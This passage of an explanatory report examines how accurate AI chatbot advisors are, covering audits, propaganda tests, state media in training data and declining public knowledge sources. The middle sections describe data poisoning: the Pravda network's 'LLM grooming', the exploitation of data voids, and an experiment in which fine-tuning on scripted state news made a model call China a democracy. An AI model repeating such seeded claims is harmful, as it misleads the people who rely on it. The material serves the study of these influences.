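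Chatbots also make statements that the pages they cite don't support. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues tested four of them on 100 false claims about health, politics and other subjects in the second half of 2025. They report in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) that the cited pages supported 86% of Perplexity's factual statements, 85% of GPT-5's, 83% of GPT-4o's and 74% of Qwen Chat's. The figures were similar whether the user seemed to believe the claim or to be checking it.

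An accurate summary of propaganda would score 100% for source support, so Vykopal and colleagues also rated the credibility of the sources. Disinformation sites appeared in about 15% of conversations with GPT-5 and 3.5% of those with Perplexity. When GPT-5 switched to a slower "thinking" mode, 86% of its rated sources were credible, compared with 70% otherwise. But the switch was automatic, so the questions may also have differed between modes.

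### Advisors against search engines

The doctors' association can't use these error rates alone to decide whether to buy an advisor, because the sources its members use now also make mistakes. An advisor that gets 10% of its answers wrong is an improvement only if the current source is wrong more often. For most people the alternative is a search engine, and the American broadcaster NPR made that comparison with NewsGuard.

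NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026. Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread the stories since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. In mid-July 2026 they put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with web access. They also entered the same questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex.

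One story blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. When asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise.

NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it opened by correcting the story, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots met all three conditions about three quarters of the time. NPR called an answer muddled if it met only some of them. Meta AI, for example, attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to a French magazine that had never published it, and did not warn until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

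NPR compared AI with search by counting only the worst failures. A chatbot or AI summary failed if it didn't challenge the false story at all. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of those they covered. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result rests on a small sample.

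This test was generous to search engines because a single good link was enough to pass, even if most people would have clicked on a different one. The chatbots' lead over search is probably larger for a hurried reader than for one who compares several links. The test was also small, in English only, and on a subject many readers would have known little about. Google objected that such questions are rare and many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links.

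Repeating the test with the same questions can be misleading if the company has already responded to the first results. After NPR shared the questions that Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. Bing would now appear to have improved if tested on those questions, whether or not it handles the next false story any better. A buyer should therefore trust an audit more if its questions are new.

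The data also suggest that the benefit of an AI summary depends on how a person searches. Xu and colleagues scored websites for credibility from 0 to 1. The sources in Google's AI summaries averaged 0.73, compared with 0.62 for all the links on the same results page, but the top three links averaged 0.75. Someone who normally reads only the first few results would get no better sources from the summary, and might get some claims that its sources don't support.

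### Advisors against human forecasters

A group that can afford experts needs to compare an AI advisor with them. Forecasting contests make this possible because people and AI systems give probabilities for the same future events and earn points once the outcomes are known. Nobody can look up the answers, and the scores don't depend on a journalist's judgement.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

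The best AI systems can therefore weigh incomplete evidence on current events about as well as skilled people. This is consistent with the audits, because forecasting questions are carefully worded and contain no false premises, and because a team of the ten best bots is likely to outperform the single advisor that most people use. But the results suggest that many of the failures the audits found come from how companies build and set up their products rather than from a limit on what AI can do. The finding by Suzgun and colleagues that over 70% of wrong answers came from missing the right source also supports this.

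### Testing an advisor before buying it

The doctors could run their own comparison by collecting questions that members recently asked and having members answer some with the advisor and others with their usual references. Specialists would then grade the answers without knowing which method produced them. Unlike an audit of the advisor alone, this would measure how well doctors do when they use it, including whether they catch its mistakes.

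Such a test needs far more than NewsGuard's 30 prompts per chatbot. If the true error rates were 5% and 10%, the association would need about 435 questions for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need fewer if it tried both methods on the same questions. It would also have to repeat the test after major updates. The questions should cover recent drug warnings as well as settled facts, because advisors do worse where reliable sources are scarce. Even then, the test could easily miss a slight slant on a single subject, like the one Velez and colleagues built into their chatbot.

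## Studies of how public text shapes what AI advisors say

Some of the errors that audits find in AI advisors begin in the public text that the advisors learn from and search.

### The supply chain of an answer

Public text reaches an AI advisor's answers through training and retrieval, which Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes as distinct information pipelines. In training, a developer collects an enormous amount of text, discards some of it and adjusts a model until it predicts the rest well. In retrieval, the advisor queries a search index when someone asks a question and writes its answer partly from the pages it gets back. Training data end some time before a model's release, so anything newer has to arrive through retrieval.

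The family doctors' association has some control at every stage, but never complete control.

| Stage | What the association can do | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | Publish its own findings | Nearly everything else |
| Training data | Choose a model whose developer filters carefully | Which text exists and is free to copy |
| Search index | Choose an advisor with a good index | Which sites the index can reach |
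| Retrieved pages | Restrict searches to approved sources | Whether an approved source covers the question |
| Answer | Require citations and a warning when sources are missing | Whether the model follows these instructions |

The doctors have the most control over retrieved pages, because they can limit the advisor to journals and agencies they trust. They can't remove anything from a finished model's training data, but a developer can choose what to leave out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a model meant to serve different languages more equally, describes removing websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin sites. The developers also filtered Russian-language text by topic, because Russia suppresses content that contradicts the official version of events. Such a filter can remove propaganda, but it can't restore the articles that censorship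 stopped people from writing.

### State media in training data

The most thorough study of this influence is *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026. Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that governments can shape AI answers by controlling the media that models learn from, even if they have no control over the AI companies. Their argument rests on six studies, five of them about China.

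In the first study, Waight and colleagues looked for government-directed text in CulturaX, an open collection of training text taken from the web. They compared its roughly 189 million Chinese-language documents with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) shared long stretches of wording with these articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. A similar comparison with Chinese Wikipedia found a twelfth as many matches.

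Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. A developer who blocked all those sites would have removed about 370,000 documents and kept 2.7 million, because the official wording had spread to other sites.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the government-directed articles and gave the models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The training data therefore probably included this material, but the test doesn't show that it affected the opinions the models express.

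The third study is the only one of the six that changed a model's training data and measured the result. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese text, and trained separate copies on scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar topics, and general Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

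This is causal evidence about one small model. The scripted articles came near the end of its training, and later examples probably influence a model more than earlier ones. Commercial training data contains the same articles among trillions of other words, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training.

In the fourth study, researchers put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that judges couldn't tell which language each had come from. Nine research assistants judged answers from GPT-3.5. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75% of the time when the question was about China, and 53% of the time, close to chance, when it was about something else. An AI judge found larger gaps in larger models, picking the answer to the Chinese prompt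 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 73% for GPT-3.5. The fifth study found the same pattern with 952 questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

These two audits show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not why. State media could be the reason, or Chinese speakers might write more favourably about China than English speakers do.

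The sixth study compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourably the models described its government and institutions in its own language compared with English. In the countries with the freest press, the models were about equally favourable in both languages, or slightly less favourable in the country's own. The pattern did not appear when the questions were about the United States or China, so the models weren't just more positive in some languages than in others. But the result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom also differ from the rest in wealth and in how much their people publish online.

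Waight and colleagues accept that each study's results could have other explanations, but argue that state influence best fits all six. The main audits used models that are now old, but the researchers also replicated the second, fourth and sixth studies with the newest models available at publication. The studies measured how favourable answers were rather than how accurate they were, and a favourable answer can be true.

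Part of the problem is that state-owned outlets often have no paywall, while publishers such as the *New York Times* are suing to stop AI companies from using their work without payment. A newspaper that restricts access to its archive protects its income but leaves governments and other persuaders with a larger share of the freely available text.

The same mechanism can work for public health. Waight and colleagues ran a smaller test on the vaccine schedules of more than 59 countries and concluded that institutions other than state media can influence models. They expect this influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot, words its main points consistently, and writes in a language with little other text online and few speakers elsewhere. A health agency in a small country might have more effect on what AI advisors tell its citizens than a much larger agency that publishes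 in English.

### When models learn from other models

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of web pages now include AI output, so training data also increasingly contain the output of earlier AI systems. *New sources of inaccuracy* describes a possible feedback loop in which AI errors pollute the training data of later models while fresh human writing becomes scarce. Researchers call the result model collapse.

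Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the idea famous in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new version on the previous version's output for nine generations. By the end, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

A simple statistical example shows how this happens. Suppose a model learns the average and variance of some measurement from 100 human examples, then generates 100 new examples from which the next model learns. With the simplest formula, the variance estimated from 100 examples is on average 1% too low. These losses compound, so the average variance falls to 37% of its original value after 100 generations and to 5% after 300. Rare cases disappear first, which in medicine could include a drug reaction that only one patient in ten thousand has.

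In this example, each model learns only from the one before it. If 10 of the 100 training examples in every generation are instead new ones from humans, the average variance settles at about 95% of its original value. Shumailov and colleagues likewise found much less damage when they kept 10% of the original human text in every round.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues later pointed out that developers usually add synthetic text to their existing data instead of replacing that data. They showed in a simple mathematical model that replacing the data makes errors grow without limit, while adding to it keeps the average error below about 1.64 times that of a model trained only on human data. But Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found in theoretical work that even one synthetic item in a thousand could eventually stop a model from improving as its training data grew.

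Developers can therefore prevent the extreme form of collapse by keeping their archives of human text and selecting synthetic text carefully. This makes it one of the easier problems for them to solve on their own, although an archive soon goes out of date.

### Deliberate seeding or data voids

For recent events, an AI advisor depends mainly on what it retrieves. A data void is a topic with few reliable sources, so a search on it returns whatever else people have published. Researchers disagree about whether Russian propaganda appears in chatbots' answers because Russia has planted it there or because chatbots come across it in data voids.

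The Pravda network appears to be an example of deliberate seeding. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes about 150 sites that publish tens of thousands of articles a week, mostly copied from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people read them. The Decoder reports that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots instead of people, a tactic known as "LLM grooming" (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025).

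At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, the Kremlin propagandist John Mark Dougan said that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated them a third of the time.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) questioned whether the seeding had worked. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four separate copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of these used the site to support a false claim.

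Alyukov and colleagues found the network's influence only where there was little other coverage. If the network had changed what the models learned in training, its influence should have appeared across many kinds of question.

| Kind of prompt | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Three broad claims that major outlets had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Five prompts from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 |
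| Five narrow claims that closely matched Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

This pattern fits the data void explanation, but the test was small. Repeating 13 prompts 32 times each shows how consistent the chatbots are on those prompts but gives little evidence about other prompts. The test also can't distinguish an accidental gap from one that somebody has filled on purpose, because both produce the same search results. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people sometimes create data voids artificially.

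Every invented event begins in a data void, since honest reporters don't write about things that never happened. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike on Ukraine. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor, but Sadeghi found several chatbots repeating the story as fact. The owner of the contaminated well could likewise publish ten articles about an invented mix-up at the town laboratory, and at first they would be the only articles on the subject.

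The two explanations, seeding and data voids, are compatible. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes how hostile states may be trying to influence chatbots by targeting data voids. But people who worry most about seeding will want AI companies to block the sites, while those who worry most about data voids will want more reliable reporting.

Even Sadeghi, whose employer NewsGuard sells data that AI companies can use to block propaganda sites, says blocking has limits. The Pravda network keeps adding new addresses. By May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing the network but still repeated Russian false claims, citing other propaganda sites instead. More than a year later, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reported that researchers were still finding sanctioned outlets in chatbots' citations.

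A much larger study, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), supports the view that such answers are uncommon. Its automated test put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even when the questions came from Kremlin propaganda, fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with it. The rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

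Differences in method probably explain much of the gap between these results and NewsGuard's. NewsGuard's audits include some questions that aren't asked in good faith, and Alyukov and colleagues say that its report counted some answers as failures even though they identified the claim as disinformation.

Even when the average rate is low, rates can be high on neglected subjects and in smaller languages. Sadeghi refers to tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, languages in which reliable alternatives are scarcer. Suzgun and colleagues found a similar disadvantage for Hindi in their audit.

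AI advisors can sometimes fill a gap in one language with sources from another. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that only a Turkish source had debunked one conspiracy theory, and that a chatbot found it and summarised it for him in English. Advisors can also warn about where a claim comes from. When NPR and NewsGuard asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT's answer included a caution that the reported numbers seemed to originate with Chinese state media. In a separate test by NewsGuard, Copilot answered the same question with a false figure from a site in a network of fake news outlets.

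### One published correction, many advisors

If data voids cause false answers, filling them should help. According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that adding fact-checks to the training data may greatly improve models' answers.

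*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four leading models on 63 fabricated stories from eight influence operations and collected 2,268 answers. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of answers, repeated it in 3%, and left it unclear whether the story was true in the remaining 16%. They rejected a story 93% of the time when a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked it, compared with 76% when none had.

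These averages imply that only about three in ten of the fabrications had a fact-check. If fact-checks caused the whole difference, debunking the rest would raise the overall rejection rate from 81% to about 93%. But fact-checkers may prefer to debunk prominent stories that other journalists also cover, which would be easier for a model to reject even without a fact-check. The models also tended to echo the wording of corrections published before their training ended, which is more direct evidence that fact-checks had some effect.

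A fact-check has to repeat a false claim to deny it, so a model trained on the fact-check might learn the claim and miss the denial. *Negation neglect* concerns models that fail to learn negations, and one reader discussing that work asked whether this happens outside experiments. The 93% rejection rate suggests that it isn't a common problem with published fact-checks.

These results mean the doctors can more easily reach people who have read the well owner's articles. If the doctors publish the laboratory's records on a page that search engines can index, many AI advisors can find it when a voter asks.

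### Curated collections and the people who fill them

An association can also give its advisor a curated collection, a set of documents chosen for their quality, to search first instead of relying on the open web.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of this approach. A team led by Matthew DeVerna gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated over 18 years, and asked them to predict which of six ratings each claim had received, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored the predictions with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts all six ratings equally.

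Without outside help, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Letting them reason at length added only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's often failed to find useful pages. The researchers then gave the models the most relevant summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. The best score was 0.90, up from 0.27 for the same setup without the summaries.

This is strong evidence that models can use a good source when they have one. But PolitiFact had already investigated the claims, and the collection contained summaries of its findings. The models only had to find the right summary and apply it, which is much easier than investigating a new claim. As Stanford notes, they might do worse on breaking news, where the evidence is incomplete.

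Other material may help models verify claims much less than fact-checking articles do. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) found that models verified claims well when they had a related fact-checking article, but that adding information from Google and Wikipedia did not significantly improve their performance. Much of the value seems to come from a person having already checked the claim.

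A licensed medical library should help in a similar way, by giving the association's advisor access to papers that free advisors can't read. But it won't help with questions that nobody has studied.

Specialist collections can have the same gaps as the public record. *MEDIAREF* (2026) describes a public store of information for judging how credible news outlets are. Models that used it often wrote vague descriptions of local newspapers. In one description, *The Jackson Sun* tried to be balanced "like many local newspapers" and might have some editorial leanings, which doesn't help a reader decide whether to trust it. *MEDIAREF* suggests that such newspapers may be reliable on local issues but too obscure for anyone to have assessed them.

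The association could fill some of these gaps itself, for example by paying members to investigate local health claims. If it kept the results in a private collection, its members would get better answers, but the voters' advisors would still find only the well owner's articles. To influence the vote, the doctors would have to make their findings freely available.

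## Measurements of public knowledge sources since 2022

Even if the doctors publish everything they know about the well, voters' AI advisors need many other people to keep publishing on every other subject. Some of the largest public sources keep detailed records of their readers and contributors, which researchers have used to find out what changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Falling activity doesn't by itself show that the public knows less, because people may only have stopped asking questions that someone had already answered.

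### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

In early 2016, programmers wrote about 110,000 questions and answers a week on Stack Overflow. The number had fallen to about 60,000 by 2022, and to about 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release.

The decline began years before ChatGPT's release, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate ChatGPT's effect. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) instead compares Stack Overflow with four similar sites whose users had less reason or opportunity to switch to ChatGPT. Two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, since OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two were mathematics sites, since early versions of ChatGPT were bad at mathematics.

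Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change on the comparison sites from the change on Stack Overflow:

log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × (1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT, otherwise 0)

The site effect accounts for some sites being busier than others, and the week effect removes anything that affects all five at once, such as a holiday. The remaining difference, β (beta), was −0.163. Since e^(−0.163) is about 0.85, Stack Overflow averaged 15% fewer posts over the six months than expected from the comparison sites. The gap grew as more people started using ChatGPT, and levelled off at about 25% by the end of April 2023.

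The method assumes that posting on the five sites would have followed parallel trends without ChatGPT, as it roughly did earlier in 2022. Some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions and used ChatGPT. If they also posted less, the true effect is larger than 25%, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound. They ended the comparison in mid-2023 because by then AI models had improved at mathematics and become available in Russia and China, so no site was left unaffected.

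The later figures show a larger drop, but it is harder to attribute to AI. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that new questions on Stack Overflow fell from 108,563 in November 2022 to 25,566 in December 2024. During that period, the site's volunteer moderators went on strike over its AI policy, and users protested against a deal that gave OpenAI their posts. The older decline also continued. Weekly posts had already been falling by about 7,000 each year, and at that rate the older decline would account for 14,000 of the 30,000 weekly posts that the site lost between May 2022 and May 2024.

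### Whether only easy questions disappeared

The early data gave no sign that the lost posts were trivial or repeated old ones, in which case losing them would do little harm. Other users' votes on new posts stayed about as favourable as before, and only an estimated 3% of posts were duplicates. Compared with the other sites, posts by experienced users fell too, by about 22% for people who had written 11 to 100 posts before and about 15% for those who had written more than 100. Posts by first-time posters, who might be expected to ask the simplest questions, fell by only 8%.

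Three years of data show a clearer change in what people ask. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. They also found that the number of questions across 30 programming languages had fallen about 80% below its earlier trend. The last column of the table combines the two results, on the assumption that Python questions also fell by 80%.

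| Difficulty | Share before ChatGPT | Share three years later | Questions left for every 100 before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33% | 7% | 1 |
| Intermediate | 53% | 35% | 7 |
| Advanced | 15% | 54% | 11 |

The published shares don't quite add up to 100%. Advanced questions now make up more than half of the total, mostly because the easier ones have nearly vanished. On these figures, the number of advanced questions also fell by more than a quarter. The real fall may be larger, since widely used languages such as Python lost more questions than obscure ones did.

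Sorting questions by difficulty is partly a matter of opinion. Four trained people sorted 324 questions to provide a standard for the AI model, and all four agreed on only 124 of them. A more mechanical measure, the number of branches and loops in the code that people posted, rose by about 5% across 13 languages. Questions have probably become harder, but the table may overstate the increase.

The missing easy questions came almost entirely from popular subjects, where AI models had the most text to learn from. Someone with such a question can usually get a good answer from an AI, so the immediate loss is small. But there may eventually be fewer people to answer hard questions, because some of them start as beginners who come to ask easy ones and stay.

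Stack Overflow has also kept its archive, which held about 60 million questions and answers in January 2026. An AI advisor can still learn from it. The shortage will appear in software that programmers started using recently, because the archive has little about it. Even there, some experienced people are still contributing. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, found that users who had mostly answered questions before ChatGPT were the most likely to ask about new subjects afterwards. About 3.3% of their questions carried a subject tag that hadn't existed before ChatGPT, compared with 1.9% for users who had mostly asked questions.

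Kim and colleagues also looked for signs that AI was helping people to contribute. People who had mostly asked questions began to post more answers per person, in language closer to ChatGPT's. But the share of their answers that askers accepted immediately fell by about two percentage points and then kept falling. The rise in answers per person was also partly due to many occasional answerers stopping, which raised the average among those who remained. In all, 4,506 people who had mostly asked questions stopped answering and 611 started, so the group's total output may well have fallen.

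### Reasoning that moved to private chats

Kallel and El Louadi object that programmers who no longer post their problems may be solving them privately with an AI. But Kim and colleagues note that no other users check a private chat and no public archive keeps it. Someone else with the same problem has to solve it again or ask an AI too.

Some evidence of this shift comes from GitHub, where programmers store code and work on it together. *Coding Alone?* followed the same developers over time and found that their output became less closely tied to their participation in public reviews, comments and discussions. Contact between people from different projects declined less than other kinds of contact. The study measured participation, so it can't show whether the developers knew less or got help elsewhere.

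Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that even if an AI company learns from private chats and passes the lessons on to its users, competing companies and everyone who relied on the public archive would have no access to the chats themselves. A public good would become a club good. A group with a subscription might notice no loss, at least until it wanted to change supplier or check where an answer came from.

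Pang and colleagues surveyed 217 people, who said they still turned to online communities for complex or ambiguous questions and for those where trust mattered. The researchers recruited many of them through such communities, however, so the survey probably missed people who had left. Pang and colleagues also report that *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* found that daily visits to Stack Overflow fell by 12% after ChatGPT's release, while Reddit forums built around conversation held up better.

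### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia has been losing ground for longer than ChatGPT has existed. Henner (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, a personal essay by a former chair of the foundation that runs it, compares 2016 with 2025:

| | 2016 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views a year, Wikipedia and its sister projects | 194 billion | 177 billion | −9% |
| New accounts a month | 317,000 | 202,000 | −36% |
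| Internet users | 3.3 billion | 6.0 billion | +83% |

Over the same period, the number of edits rose by 37%. Henner concludes that fewer people are doing more of the work, and that AI is speeding up a decline it didn't start. He says younger people scroll through fragments on their phones and rarely read articles. He also thinks the encyclopedia has never been better, so the drop in readers and new editors hasn't yet damaged it.

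Counting human readers is difficult because many visitors are programs. Pew Research Center reports that bots and other automated visitors viewed Wikipedia more than 88 billion times in 2025, nearly half as often as people view it in an average year. Wikipedia's traffic rose unexpectedly around May 2025. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* reports that the visitors looked human but were bots built to avoid detection. After reclassifying the visits from March to August, Wikipedia's staff found that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% from a year earlier.

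*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) isolated one of the many possible causes of the 8% fall, Google's AI Overviews. Google introduced these summaries to all American users in May 2024 but didn't bring them to the European Union until 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan could therefore compare about half a million English articles with the same articles in German or French.

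| Search visits per article per month | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| The same articles in German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

Visits to English articles fell to 84.3% of their earlier level, and visits to German articles fell to 89.2%. The first figure is 94.5% of the second, so English articles lost about 5.5% of their visits relative to German ones. The same comparison with French gives 4.8%. The average of the two estimates is equivalent to about 100 million search visits a month. But more than two thirds of the English decline also occurred in German, where AI Overviews can't explain it. Attributing the whole English decline to AI would make the effect look three times as large.

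The estimate mixes people who saw the summaries with many who didn't. If only American readers were affected, their search visits must have fallen by about 13%. The fall would be smaller if the summaries' later spread to other countries also had an effect. The result also depends on the languages otherwise moving together. It would no longer be statistically secure if an unrelated gap had opened between English and German that was more than 40% as large as the biggest one before the summaries arrived. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure.

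Effects also vary by subject, but less clearly. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) reviews research in which articles that resemble ChatGPT's output lost more readers than articles that don't. Page views for some scientific subjects fell slightly, but the researchers who found this weren't sure AI was responsible. According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, the evidence that people also edit the ChatGPT-like articles less is weaker than the evidence on reading.

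Readers matter to Wikipedia because some of them become editors or donors. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site, estimates that Wikipedia has about 1.5 billion readers a month and 273,000 editors, or about one editor for every 5,500 readers. It says that nearly 90% of visitors have historically come through Google and describes this flow as being in "structural decline". According to The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, the foundation aims to keep the drop in page views from Google below 10% by the end of December. Contributions may not fall in proportion to readership, though, since edits have risen for years while new registrations fell.

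AI companies also add to Wikipedia's costs. Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025) report in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* that programs collecting content in bulk account for 65% of the Wikimedia Foundation's most expensive traffic. Bandwidth used to download images, audio and video grew by half between January 2024 and April 2025. Part of the money donors give to support an encyclopedia for people now pays for supplying content to AI developers.

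### AI as a contributor to Wikipedia

AI can also add to the public record, particularly in languages with few volunteers. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) studied WikiVault, an AI tool that editors use on Korean Wikipedia. In the week of a WikiVault edit, existing articles grew to about nine times the length they would otherwise have had. Four weeks later they were still 2.6 times as long and had about twice as many views.

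These gains may overstate the benefit. The estimate for views is very uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 6% more to almost four times as many, and editors may have chosen subjects that were already becoming popular. A longer article isn't necessarily more accurate. Noroozian and colleagues warn that AI text can look well researched while containing factual errors and bad citations, and that small communities have the fewest people to check it. For a Korean reader whose alternative was a two-line article, a long article with a few mistakes may still be better. But AI advisors are also trained on Wikipedia and could repeat those mistakes to people who never visit it.

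### Visits to news sites

News publishers have more to lose than Wikipedia when AI answers replace visits, because many of them depend on advertising revenue. When a search showed an AI summary, 26% of sessions ended there, compared with 16% when it didn't. This difference doesn't establish how many visits the summaries prevent, because Google may show them mainly for simple questions, after which people would have stopped searching anyway.

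An experiment can avoid this problem. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe one from 2026 in which Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen followed 1,000 people for two weeks. AI Overviews substantially reduced clicks on ordinary search results, and the effect was considerably larger than the one on Wikipedia. The participants were volunteers who searched unusually often, so the average person may behave differently. The experiment also covered websites in general, not just news sites.

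People click through to sources even less often from chatbots. Henner cites research in which they did so from 0.33% of chatbot answers, compared with 8.6% of Google searches.

Being summarised doesn't hurt every site. Reddit forums gained comments and commenters after AI Overviews began drawing on them, according to another study that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe. Reddit is among the sources the summaries link to most often, although it seldom ranked at the top of the ordinary results. Similarly, Spanish publishers lost visitors when Google News, which listed headlines and links, shut down in Spain. But AI summaries may not help publishers the way Google News did, because a good summary can replace the article instead of making people want to read it, as a headline does.

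Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a publisher earns about $9 to $31 in advertising for every thousand page views. If the newspaper in the town with the contaminated well lost 100,000 visits a month, at one page view each, it would lose roughly $900 to $3,100 a month, which might pay for part of a reporter. It is still unclear whether newspapers respond by reporting less, since the publishers that Zhao and Berman studied lost visitors but did not advertise fewer editorial jobs.

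### How much text is synthetic

The best recent estimate is still Visokay and colleagues' figure of about 24% of web pages. Such estimates start from the share of pages that a detector flags, which then needs correcting for the detector's mistakes:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

If a detector flags 24.3% of pages, catches 95% of synthetic pages and wrongly flags 2% of human ones, the true synthetic share is 24%. If it wrongly flags 5% of human pages instead, the true share is about 21%. If the false-positive rate is 2% but the detector catches only 80% of synthetic pages, because people have reworded many of them, the true share is about 29%. Errors of this size affect the estimate but don't change the overall conclusion. They mattered much more in early 2023, when a 2% false-positive rate could have produced most of the flags.

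A larger uncertainty is how to interpret the 24% figure. It can include pages where AI only polished a few sentences, and it measures the share of pages rather than the share of what people read. If people did 90% of their reading on the web's most central sites, where about 12% of pages contained AI text, and the rest on the least connected sites, where 28% did, about 14% of the pages they read would contain AI text. Marchal and colleagues cite a lower estimate, about 9%, for new articles in American newspapers.

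AI advisors may retrieve more synthetic text than their users would. A person looking for news tends to go to a few familiar sites, while an advisor answering a narrow question uses whatever pages match it, including some that hardly any other site links to. A doctor who asks an advisor about a rare side effect may therefore get an answer from pages that are more likely to be synthetic than the ones she reads herself, though the answer is not necessarily less accurate.

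### Scientific publishing and the enclosure argument

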